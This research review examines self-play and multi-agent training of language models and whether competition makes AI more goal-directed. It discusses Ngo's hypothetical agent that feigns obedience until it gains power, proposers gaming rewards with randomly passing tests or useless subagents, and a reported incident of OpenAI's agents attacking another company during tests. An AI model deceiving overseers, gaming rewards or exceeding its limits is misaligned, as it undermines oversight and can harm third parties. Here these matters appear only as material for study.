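Wei and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model. After self-play training, it solved 10.4 percentage points more of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points more in the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead throughout of a second copy trained on the same projects, with the same settings and for the same 150 steps, but using issue descriptions and tests from people. This is the best evidence that self-made problems can be better than human ones, although the comparison doesn't count the extra computation needed to validate the bugs.

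### When the model marks its own work

R-Zero has no outside checker. It makes two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn. The solver answers each mathematics question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct, so the s in R-Zero's reward is the share of attempts that give that answer. The solver trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten attempts do so.

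| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Seven mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 26.3% |
| Questions from an untrained proposer | 45.0% | 28.5% |
| R-Zero | 49.9% | 31.2% |
| Human-labelled problems | 50.6% | 32.1% |
| Both kinds of problem | 51.0% | 33.1% |

Training with R-Zero worked almost as well as training on human-labelled problems, and combining the two worked slightly better than either. The abstract gives a gain in mathematics of 6.5 points, which is smaller than the gain in this table. Here too, Huang and colleagues don't show that the methods used equal computation, and R-Zero requires training a second model. The results also come mainly from Qwen models, so the objection that even random rewards can improve those models applies again.

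Kuba and colleagues tried the approach on open-ended requests, with a separate model scoring the answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the original model's. Against itself, the original would win a third of comparisons, lose a third and tie a third. The zero-sum version won 40.1%, and a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%.

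In some runs, however, the zero-sum game eventually decayed into "adversarial nonsense". With one scoring model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code was no use. Kuba and colleagues fixed this by giving both roles an added score for the quality of the exchange. The game was then no longer zero-sum, and training could continue indefinitely. The win rate was about the same, at 40.6%.

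### Why the gains run out

R-Zero's gains don't last. Huang and colleagues found that a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round and the 4-billion-parameter model after three. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, continued for ten rounds and found that Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 46.2% to 49.1% in round three, then fell to 34.6%.

One cause is that the solver's majority vote, which supplies the labels, becomes less reliable as the questions get harder. In the first round 79% of the labels matched GPT-4o's answers, and in the third 63% did. But wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate check the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when fewer than half were.

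Many of the later questions also made no sense. In samples that GPT-5.6 Sol checked, the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter made this worse, as only 27.6% of the questions it kept were valid. A question with a missing condition leads the solver to give conflicting answers, much as a hard question does, so it passes the filter and earns the proposer a high reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly criticizes this reward for measuring "only how confused the solver is".

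Li and colleagues tested how much the invalid questions matter by training two copies of the model on 1,273 questions each. Both copies received the same 766 valid questions. The first copy also received 507 invalid questions, and the second received repaired versions of them. The first copy finished at 46.5% and the second at 49.9%.

The questions also became more alike. By round five, three types made up 59.5% of a sample. R-Zero penalises repetition but compares only the wording, so a proposer can avoid the penalty by rephrasing a question or changing its numbers. The penalty treated the most common type as 22 different ones. *CS224R Final Report*, a student project at Stanford, gives a small example of the same failure. Its proposer settled on a single hard difficulty, and the solver scored 40.5%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training. A stronger reward for diversity raised the solver's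 score to about 51%, roughly what randomly generated problems achieved.

Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, deals with both problems. It first teaches the solver to reject invalid questions, and the proposer then loses points for any question the solver rejects in most of its attempts. The original model also compares each new question with eight others, and the proposer earns nothing if any of them is the same type. A question has about a 43% chance of passing this check if 10% of the other questions are the same type, but only a 6% chance if 30% are.

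R-Quest reached 51.6% within five rounds and 51.9% in the tenth. This is probably the clearest demonstration so far that such training can continue without collapsing. However, the last five rounds added only 0.3 points to its best score, so the result is better evidence of stability than of open-ended improvement. R-Quest also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol to label the examples that taught the solver to recognize invalid questions. Performance collapsed in the later rounds when the researchers removed the validity check, and declined more mildly when they removed the novelty check.

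### What an outside checker can't fix

Running code solves the problem of wrong labels, because the answer no longer depends on the solver's vote. But it doesn't show whether a problem is worth solving. Brown's example is a proposer that gets the most reward when the solver succeeds half the time. The proposer could flip a coin and have the solver guess the result every time, and the solver would keep being right half the time without learning anything.

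Wei and colleagues describe a software version of this trick. With eight attempts per bug, their proposer does best when the solver succeeds roughly one time in four or five. A proposer that controls the tests could write one that passes at random at that rate. Requiring the test to give the same result every time it runs on the same code wouldn't prevent this, because the proposer could make the result depend on an arbitrary calculation from the text of the solver's code.

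A proposer could also follow the rules but teach very little. It might set multiplication problems and add digits whenever the solver improved. Every problem would have a correct answer and suitable difficulty, but the solver would learn only long multiplication. Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical. The failure they saw in practice was simpler. A proposer without detailed instructions mostly made trivial one-line changes to the code. Instructions to delete substantial pieces of code, or to undo past improvements, produced more useful bugs.

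They conclude that proposer-solver training should not run to its limit the way self-play in Go can, because the proposer's best strategy may be useless to the solver. They recommend basing problems on large amounts of varied, real material and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. They point out that someone who could practise only with a Python interpreter might master Python but would never learn what real software projects contain.

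Newer systems therefore use more information from outside the model. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and solver with a search tool, and *SCOPE* (2026) generates open-ended tasks from documents. SCOPE's tasks have no single right answer, so a copy of the original model writes the marking criteria and grades the responses. This extends the method to more kinds of work, but it again relies on a model's judgement.

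### Is this competition?

*Agent0*, a similar system for models that use tools, calls the relationship between proposer and solver a "symbiotic competition". In Absolute Zero and self-play SWE-RL, the two roles' rewards conflict as long as the solver sometimes succeeds, because a harder problem earns the proposer more. But if the solver always fails, the proposer earns nothing or loses points. So unlike a chess player, the proposer benefits when its opponent sometimes wins. This makes it closer to a teacher, like the maze designer in PAIRED.

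The ablations also suggest that opposition contributes fairly little. When Zhao and colleagues had the model propose problems but rewarded it only for solving them, its average score fell from 46.8% to 45.4%, and about four-fifths of the gain remained. The score fell more, to 43.8%, when they stopped showing the proposer past examples that its new problems had to differ from. Wei and colleagues rewarded their proposer only for valid bugs, regardless of how the solver did, and found the difference "largely negligible".

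R-Zero provides the strongest evidence for training the proposer. With an untrained proposer, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model made only a third of the gain in mathematics that it made with a trained one, though the 8-billion-parameter model made about two-thirds. Part of the benefit comes from varied questions. Removing the penalty for repetition lowered the smaller model's score by 3.3 points, even though the proposer was still rewarded for difficult questions.

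Self-play SWE-RL includes something close to a control with saved opponents. Wei and colleagues trained a model only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, and it did worse than the model that kept producing new bugs. This could mean that training works better when the problems keep pace with the solver's ability. But the self-play model also practised writing bugs, which requires finding tests and understanding how the parts of a project work together. The comparison can't separate the benefit of new problems from the benefit of that practice.

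Absolute Zero, Language Self-Play and self-play SWE-RL all use one network as both proposer and solver, so whatever it learns in one role can help in the other. R-Zero did better with two networks. Huang and colleagues found that performance peaked at 49.1% in the third round with separate networks, but at 47.3% in the first round with a single network. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself, and the single network's labels were less accurate from the start. If so, separate networks helped by making the labelling more independent, and the proposer didn't need to be a stronger rival.

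## Does competition make a system more goal-directed?

Some researchers expect competition to make a system pursue its goals harder, or acquire goals that nobody gave it. Richard Ngo made the fullest argument for this. It is plausible, but it relies more on evidence from human evolution than on experiments. Researchers could now test it using existing measures of goal-directedness. The systems that work longest on their own seem to have gained this ability mostly from training without rivals.

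### How rivals could shape goals

In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), Ngo imagines agents training together in a large simulated world. He predicts that the reward won't directly encourage their most intelligent behaviour. For example, if agents are rewarded only for the virtual food they gather, competition with each other might push them to work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment had already produced a small example of this. The hiders learned to lock away ramps, although they were rewarded only for staying out of sight.

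Some of these behaviours help in almost any contest, and Ngo expects these to include gathering resources and building coalitions. If they keep leading to reward, an agent may come to pursue them for their own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any goal will find certain things, such as resources, useful for reaching it. Ngo distinguishes the two ideas because Bostrom starts with an agent that already has a goal, while Ngo is asking how training gives an agent its goals.

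Ngo's analogy with humans suggests that such motives could survive fine-tuning, a later and shorter period of training on the real task. Ngo compares the multi-agent phase to human evolution, and fine-tuning to the few years a person spends learning a job. Evolution selected for almost none of today's jobs, but people learn them anyway and keep the drives they evolved with.

Ngo gives the example of an agent that has learned to amass resources and is then fine-tuned to be a CEO, a job in which its developers don't want it to hoard resources for itself. Fine-tuning might remove the motive, or the agent might realise that it can amass more in the long run by pretending to obey until it has more power. Either way, it would look like a good CEO. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one extra inference, while the first requires removing a goal that a very long period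 of training had reinforced.

The example's strongest point is that if both CEOs behave identically during fine-tuning, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor the honest one. But the example assumes that the agent has a motive and can plan how to act on it. An agent that hoards purely out of habit can't decide to wait, and fine-tuning might change the habit. Ngo himself thought GPT-3 came closest to his picture among the AI systems of 2020, but he wasn't sure it was useful to describe it as having motivations.

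*Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021) suggests that competition with other people plausibly drove the development of human deception, manipulation and hunger for power. Systems trained only to answer questions or do other limited tasks might therefore be safer and less goal-directed. This is one of eight claims the paper presents as worth investigating, and its author says he doesn't believe all of them as stated.

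Ngo later told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that humans are comparatively good at expanding into new areas, gathering resources and fighting, and less specialised in things like mathematical research. He attributed this to the environment we evolved in. He hoped that AI systems would surpass people at the useful activities before the worrying ones. His argument is about skills more than motives, but it also implies that what a system trains on matters a great deal.

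### Honesty evolved among rivals too

One reader of *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* replied that honesty also evolved in people who lived among rivals. Human evolution therefore doesn't show that multi-agent training favours deception. A system trained alone to please human judges might be at least as deceptive.

Another reader objected that honesty evolved only because particular conditions favoured it, and the discussion turned to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's arithmetic about altruism. Suppose a rare gene makes you jump into a river to save a drowning child, with a one in ten chance of drowning yourself. If the child is yours, it has a one in two chance of carrying the gene, so on average the gene saves five copies of itself for each one it loses. The advantage is very slight if the child is your first cousin.

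Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such effect unless the designer includes it in the reward. A self-play opponent is a copy of the agent, so it is more closely related to the agent than a child is to a parent, but in a zero-sum game the agent gains nothing when its copy does well. Team games reward cooperation within a team and rivalry between teams. Whether training with others encourages honesty should therefore depend heavily on which agents share the reward. Agents might also learn to be honest with each other but not with people, as the first reader pointed out.

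A separate reply is that Ngo's worry also applies to agents trained without rivals. He concedes much of this in the opening note of *Multi-agent safety*, where he writes that when a single agent trains in a complex environment, challenges from the environment could play the same role as challenges from other agents. An agent alone in a simulated wilderness with long winters could learn to hoard food. A reader of the post likewise saw the feigned obedience as a case of the "inner alignment problem", which can occur in many kinds of training and in which a system learns goals other than those its training was meant to teach.

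I think this reply rebuts only part of the argument. An agent can learn to hoard from scarcity alone, but it can't learn to form alliances or deceive without others to interact with.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Testing any of this requires a measure of goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can reasonably attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

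1. Choose a candidate goal.
2. For every level of success at that goal, find the policy that achieves it while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible.
3. Pick the one of these policies that best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. Score how much better it predicts them than the assumption that the system chooses at random.

Prediction is scored by the average logarithm of the probability given to each choice the system makes. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If it goes towards the cheese with probability p, the best prediction also gives that move probability p, and the score is

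MEG = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 (ln 2) |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. Scores can be higher in tasks with more decisions or more options, so a fair comparison gives both systems the same choices.

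When the goal is unknown, the method can search for the one that best explains the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent heading for a target on a small grid. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the agent's score for the goal of reaching the target fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for the goal found by the search stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, which fit a narrower goal than the one the researchers had set. A high score for a goal therefore doesn't prove that the system has exactly that goal.

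MEG would be useful for testing Ngo's argument because it can measure how strongly a system pursues something that isn't part of its reward, such as stored food. But a higher score could just reflect more skill. A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may want it as much as one that always finds it, but have a worse sense of smell.

### Measuring effort separately from skill

The measure that Everitt and colleagues use avoids this problem by allowing for a system's abilities. As a formula, it is

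goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

In March and April 2025, researchers tested language models on tasks with simulated blocks, including building the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height, so a careful builder would measure each block several times. The researchers first tested how accurately a model could measure a block when it had nothing else to do. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured as accurately during the full task. For example, if random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres and a model's abilities should give it 17, a model whose towers average 16 scores 0.5, because 16 is halfway between the two.

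Most models were not fully goal-directed on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they were still well below what its abilities allowed.

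The models ranked roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. It didn't simply depend on skill, since GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower from a given plan but no better than other models when it also had to make the plan. Today's models are much more capable and may score quite differently, but the method still applies.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) first tests an agent's abilities, then changes the agent's surroundings and checks whether the model's internal activity contains information about the goal. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour.

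Researchers could test the effect of competition by giving the block tasks to two copies of a model, only one of which had trained against learning rivals. A rival that measured more carefully would build taller towers, so competition might well discourage carelessness. But a reward for height could do the same without a rival. The test would also fail to detect a case like Ngo's CEO, which could score perfectly on its assigned task while pursuing another goal.

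### What an agent needs in order to pursue many goals

Competition might instead make a system better at planning, and so able to pursue longer-term goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, regardless of how it was trained. This world model is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another.

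The theorem covers goals with up to n steps. It allows the agent a failure rate δ, which means that the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If an action has a true probability P of producing a certain result, an observer can work out P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose an action works half the time, and the agent does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps. The error is then at most 0.1, or at most 0.05 if the goals can be up to 201 steps. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent can still reveal an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

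The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, a maintenance robot could be told to either repair a machine or find an engineer. If it looks for the engineer, that suggests the repair was less likely to succeed. With enough well-chosen pairs of options, the agent's choices reveal the probabilities. The result doesn't apply to agents whose goals involve only the immediate effect of their next action. These agents can behave perfectly without learning a world model.

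In a small simulated environment, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, although the theorem assumes agents don't fail this way. The models' average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem gives little support to the idea that rivals are necessary, since its proof uses simple tasks for one agent. Richens and colleagues suggest that it could "explain away" theories such as Robin Dunbar's, in which social complexity drove the evolution of advanced mental abilities. That goes further than the theorem, which shows what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many goals, but not what led it to acquire that ability. Rivals could still have been one reason long-term planning was useful to our ancestors.

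Having a world model also doesn't show that an agent has strong motives. The theorem doesn't even show that the agent uses its model to plan. If an agent trained competitively and an agent trained alone could achieve the same range of goals, both would contain a world model, so finding a world model in the first agent wouldn't show that competition had made it more goal-directed.

The theorem also assumes that the environment's probabilities stay fixed, which isn't true while an opponent is learning but could be once training ends and the opponent's policy is frozen. The original proof requires the agent to see its whole environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

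### Why game champions are weak evidence

The strongest products of competitive training are programs like AlphaZero, which steer very effectively towards winning but pursue nothing outside their games. This is weak evidence against Ngo, because AlphaZero can only choose moves. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's goal-directedness score is always zero for an outcome it can't affect. AlphaZero would therefore score zero for an outcome like keeping its computer switched on, however self-play had changed it. Ngo's argument is about rich simulated worlds, where an agent has other things to pursue.

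The wrestling agents trained by Bansal and colleagues are slightly more relevant. They coped with gusts of wind better than an agent that had trained alone, but that could simply reflect better balance.

### Long tasks without rivals

Language models provide better evidence about autonomy, the other common meaning of "agentic". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures autonomy by time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original study, gives these figures.

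| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 minutes |
| o3 | Nearly 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The update uses a different set of tasks, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table.

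The same proportional increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth in time horizons less impressive, but most of the recent growth is beyond 30 minutes.

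The cause seems to be largely reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reports that time horizons doubled about every seven months until 2024 and about every three and a half months since. It suggests that this may be because companies expanded reinforcement learning, but also mentions that models may have gained from using more computation while answering. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning.

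As far as developers have described it, most of this training doesn't involve competing against another learning agent. The growth in time horizons is therefore good evidence that a system can become much more autonomous without competition. Competition might still increase autonomy further, and companies don't publish enough about their training to rule out that other learning agents contributed to the growth.

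Autonomy differs from goal-directedness, but long tasks require persistence. In one test, Everitt and colleagues had models build a tower that fell once it reached a certain height, and recorded whether the models rebuilt it. Apart from the Gemini models, those more likely to rebuild also tended to be more goal-directed on the other tasks. A model that spends hours fixing software needs similar persistence when its first attempts fail, and training on long tasks rewards it for carrying on.

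The gains have been weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Competition might help with such work because a contest can have a winner even when nobody knows the right answer, but someone would still have to judge the contest well.

### An experiment to test Ngo's argument

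None of these studies measured goal-directedness while changing only whether the opponents learn. The drone-racing experiments came fairly close to isolating competition, but they measured how well the drones flew and raced. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training against fixed opponents, but they measured test scores and skill at games.

A suitable experiment could use a simulated world in which agents gather, store and steal food. Every run would start with the same network and use the same total computation. The reward would count only food eaten.

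| Run | What the learner faces | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rivals | Other agents that learn alongside it | Its own food |
| Saved rivals | Frozen copies of those agents, in the order in which they developed | Its own food |
| No rivals | Storms and rot that destroy food about as often as the rivals stole it | Its own food |
| Learning partners | Other agents that learn alongside it | Food shared equally by all |

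After training, each agent would enter a new world where food is plentiful and storing it brings no benefit. The researchers would first check that every agent was able to store food, then give each one a series of choices between eating and adding to a store. An agent that chose to store food 75% of the time would have a MEG score of 0.13 per choice, and one that chose at random would score zero. The researchers would also need to record which option each agent favored, because an agent that chose to eat 75% of the time would score 0.13 too.

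To test the CEO example, researchers could fine-tune all the agents with a penalty for hoarding, show them a signal whenever the penalty applied, and then remove the signal. If hoarding returned mainly in the agents that had trained with learning rivals, that would support Ngo's claim that such motives survive fine-tuning. But it wouldn't show whether the agents had been pretending to obey or had just learned a habit of not hoarding when they saw the signal. Examining their internal activity for signs of planning could help distinguish the two.

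If learning rivals produced more hoarding than saved rivals, that would be evidence that the rivals' adaptation mattered. If both produced more than storms did, opponents would matter even when they didn't learn. If storms produced just as much, scarcity would be enough, as the reply about single agents suggests. Less hoarding among partners would suggest that sharing the reward can prevent the motive from developing. The researchers would need to repeat each run many times, because agents trained the same way can develop different habits by chance.

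## Is the training of today's leading models competitive?

The leading AI companies run large teams of agents, and at least some of them train models to work in such teams. The team training they have disclosed is nearly all cooperative, and in the best-documented case only one agent in the team learns. But the companies leave a lot undisclosed, and they have some reasons to add competition.

### Running agents together and training them together

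In many multi-agent products, the agents work together without any change to their networks. OpenAI, for example, lets developers who build on its GPT-5.6 models run several agents that split up a job and exchange messages. The models stay the same, just as a chess program does when it analyses ten positions in ten windows. Other agents can lastingly change a model's abilities or goals only if the results of working with them feed back into its training.

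*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) is mainly about an attack that OpenAI's agents made on another company during tests, but it also describes some multi-agent training. The agents normally train in isolation from one another, but in "some fraction of samples" an agent can delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate. OpenAI believes this training taught its models to look for other agents even where they were supposed to work alone.

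Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, suspects that whenever the agents met others in training, the setting was highly cooperative, according to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, a Chinese account of a podcast interview. Brown is unsure even though he works in this area at OpenAI, so his remark is better evidence about the general character of the training than about every part of it.

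Less is known about Anthropic. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, finds public evidence only of subagent training at the leading laboratories. In this training, a model learns to carry out tasks from an orchestrator. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably does this too, but the company hasn't confirmed it. He also reports OpenAI's view that subagent training made its agents more willing to defer to other agents. A laboratory could show whether its own models' training is competitive by publishing how much of it involves other agents, whether those agents are learning too, and how they share the reward.

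### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

The Chinese company Moonshot has been much more open. Its technical report on one of its models, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), describes a method called parallel-agent reinforcement learning.

1. The orchestrator receives a task that would take one agent a very long time, such as collecting facts from many independent sources. Nothing in the instructions tells it to delegate.
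2. It either uses a tool itself or creates a group of subagents and writes each of them an assignment.
3. The subagents work at the same time. Each one is a frozen copy of the model, saved at an earlier point in training.
4. The orchestrator reads their results much as it would read a web page, and then delegates again or gives its answer.
5. The system scores the attempt, and reinforcement learning adjusts only the orchestrator.

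Moonshot froze the subagents for two reasons. If twenty subagents contribute to a wrong answer, the score doesn't show which of them made the mistake, and some may have done excellent work. Training all the agents at once was also likely to be unstable, since each would have to adjust to others that kept changing. To save computation, Moonshot started with small subagents and replaced them with larger ones later.

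The reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the orchestrator solved the whole task. Training on this term alone led to what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself. This happens easily because an orchestrator that delegates badly at first gets better results alone, so it stops delegating before it can learn to do it well. The first term therefore rewards it for creating subagents.

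That reward can encourage a different trick, creating many subagents with nothing useful to do. The middle term counters this by rewarding subtasks that the subagents finish. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

Moonshot also limits how long an attempt can take, measured in critical steps. An attempt consists of a series of stages, and each stage lasts as long as the orchestrator's own steps plus those of its slowest subagent:

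critical steps = Σ (S_main + max S_sub).

Suppose a search takes 60 steps, and delegating it takes the orchestrator one more.

| Division of the work | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator works alone | 60 | 60 |
| Three subagents take 40, 10 and 10 steps | 61 | 41 |
| Three subagents take 20 steps each | 61 | 21 |
| Six subagents take 15 steps each, including 5 to understand the task | 91 | 16 |

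Dividing the work evenly saves the most time for a given number of subagents. The last row is the fastest even though it requires 50% more work, because critical steps measure waiting time, not total work.

The method seems to have worked. In wide searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The F1 score, which is high only if an agent finds most of the right items and few wrong ones, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. Moonshot also says on the Kimi website that K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents, and that the swarm saves more time when the required quality is higher.

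The gain in speed is more convincing evidence for the method than the gain in accuracy. On WideSearch, a test of this kind of search, Moonshot allowed the orchestrator and every subagent up to 100 steps each, so a swarm could do far more work in total than one agent under the same limit. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of having subagents. Separating them would require testing the same subagents with an untrained orchestrator.

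This isn't competition, because the subagents have no goals opposed to the orchestrator's and they don't learn. They are as fixed as the tic-tac-toe script, so this counts as single-agent training even when it involves a hundred agents.

Moonshot's later models may differ. By July 2026 it had released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models (Fortune, 2026). The Fortune article doesn't cover how K3's agents were trained. The White House has accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5. If that is true, K3 could have picked up behaviors that Fable 5 learned through Anthropic's training methods, which are mostly undisclosed.

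### When the whole team learns

Subagents can also be trained instead of frozen. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) gives a recipe for training a small swarm for about $50. According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary, four agents share one small Qwen model. Each holds a number from 1 to 99, and they must exchange messages until one can submit the full list in order. The team receives a common reward, minus a penalty for the amount of text it writes.

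Over 75 updates, the success rate rose from 6.6% to 82.3%, while the text per team fell by 37%. The trained model also solved 26 of 32 held-out problems. An untrained team given eight tries at each problem solved 37.5% and used about thirteen times as much text.

This is fully multi-agent training, because every partner changes as the learner does. But as the agents improve, they make the task easier for each other, while improving rivals would make it harder. Nothing here raises the difficulty as they improve, so the swarm has no autocurriculum like the one that drove hide-and-seek. The agents could also have developed a private way of talking that works only among copies of themselves, as happened to some extent with the laser-tag players that trained in pairs. Testing them with partners from another training run would show whether they did.

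### More agents as a way to spend more computation

If the companies aren't mainly interested in rivalry, they may want so many agents for speed, which is the reason Brown gives in his interview with Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*. Reasoning models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for a reply. Several agents can do the thinking in parallel, though Brown said this is less efficient than one agent working for longer, because no single agent has the whole context.

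*OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜* (程, 2026), a fuller Chinese transcript, gives Brown's figures for GPT-5.6. In its Ultra mode, four agents work together by default. On some tests they finish in about half the time one agent would take, so the user pays for about twice as much work (4 × ½). Sixteen agents are faster still but slightly less efficient. The time saved also depends on the task. Web search divides up very well and mathematics fairly well, but Brown doubts that 10,000 agents would write a better novel than one.

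OpenAI used 10,000 agents on one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) describes the problem as whether the Navier-Stokes equations for the flow of fluids break down. The agents solved it in 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), an average of 13 million per agent. At that pace, a single agent would need about a century to write as much, though it might not need to write that much to solve the problem.

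This result is remarkable, but it's weak evidence for the value of multiple agents. Brown gave them less than 10% of the credit and attributed the result mainly to the strength of the underlying model. OpenAI hasn't tried the problem with a single agent, and Brown said a full set of comparisons at this scale would cost too much.

The agents had no fixed hierarchy, unlike Kimi's. Brown argued that designed hierarchies waste effort, because two subagents with similar assignments usually can't talk to each other, and one that doesn't understand its assignment has to guess or give up. OpenAI instead gives its agents a simple tool for sending messages and lets them organise themselves. He recalled a case in which two agents had different answers, questioned each other's reasoning and agreed on one of them, and the agent that had been wrong told the rest. Their disagreement improved the answer,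 but neither stood to gain from winning the argument.

### Forty-five agents looking for bugs

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compared coordinated and independent agents more directly. In the coordinated version, 45 agents received the same instructions to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual computer, and they shared a forum where they could plan and check one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. In the independent version, each agent searched an assigned part of the code without contact with the others.

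| Claude Mythos Preview agents | Vulnerabilities | Tokens | Vulnerabilities per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Independent | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

The coordinating agents seem three times as efficient partly because about half of their 266 finds were outside the core code to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable. Half of 266 finds is still nearly five per million tokens, so the coordinating agents may have kept a modest lead, but the figures are too rounded to establish one.

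Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches. The coordinating agents could search wherever they expected to find the most vulnerabilities, and they built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of bug. Some of their advantage therefore came from the freedom to choose where to look, which Anthropic could also have given to agents working alone.

Coordination was much harder when the agents depended on each other's work. Anthropic had teams of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Agents based on two older models made many conflicting changes that never made it into the game. Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad. Anthropic concludes that greater intelligence doesn't automatically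 make agents better at coordinating, which gives developers a reason to train for it.

### Learning from records of teamwork

A model can also learn from records of a team's finished work. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xue et al., 2026) used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as orchestrator, subagents and judge. For each of a small set of research tasks, the model wrote a plan specifying the subagents' roles, the order of their work and what each had to report. It then tried the plan, judged the result and revised the plan. After several attempts with the best plan, the model picked the best results. A copy of the model then learned to imitate the full record of how the team had produced them, without seeing the plan.

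An outside model preferred the work of the copy trained on a team's records to the original model's work 68.3% of the time. A copy trained on records of one agent working alone won 64.0% of the time, despite having about 1.4 times as much training text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a team's records are easier to learn from because they separate the skill of dividing up a task from the skill of carrying out a small part of it.

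The difference is small and may not be due to teamwork alone. The team's records came from plans the model had already refined, so better planning could explain part of the advantage. The attempts compete to become training material, but only by score, as in population-based training.

### What could make training more competitive

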